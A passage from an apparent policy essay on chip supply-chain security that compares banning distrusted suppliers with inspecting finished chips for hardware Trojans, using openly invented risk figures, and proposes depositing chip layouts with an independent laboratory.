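The weakness is that other suppliers can be dishonest too, or have a dishonest employee. Suppose ten companies have enough access to a chip to insert a Trojan. Two are in a country the buyer distrusts, and the chance that each will do so is 5 in 1,000. For each of the other eight it is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is about

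2 × 5 + 8 × 1 = 18 in 1,000.

If the buyer replaces the two distrusted companies with others like the remaining eight, the risk falls to about 10 in 1,000. The ban removes almost half of the total risk but leaves the risk from the original eight unchanged. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the data to calculate real ones. A ban also excludes honest companies, and the Ford case shows that it can apply to a product whose software comes from the buyer's own country.

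Inspecting the product can reveal tampering no matter who did it. It can also find innocent mistakes, such as the missing access check that Hasan and colleagues found in NVIDIA's open accelerator design. But inspection is slow, and carmakers rarely have the chip layout it requires. If the law required inspection without giving inspectors the layout, carmakers would probably submit more supplier documents and learn little about the circuit.

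A regulator could combine the two approaches for accelerators by requiring chip companies to deposit their layouts with an independent laboratory. The laboratory would buy finished chips on the open market and compare them with the layouts. This would expose many changes made at a factory in any country, without giving the design to a rival or a foreign government. It would not expose a Trojan added during design, so the choice of supplier would still matter most against that kind of attack.
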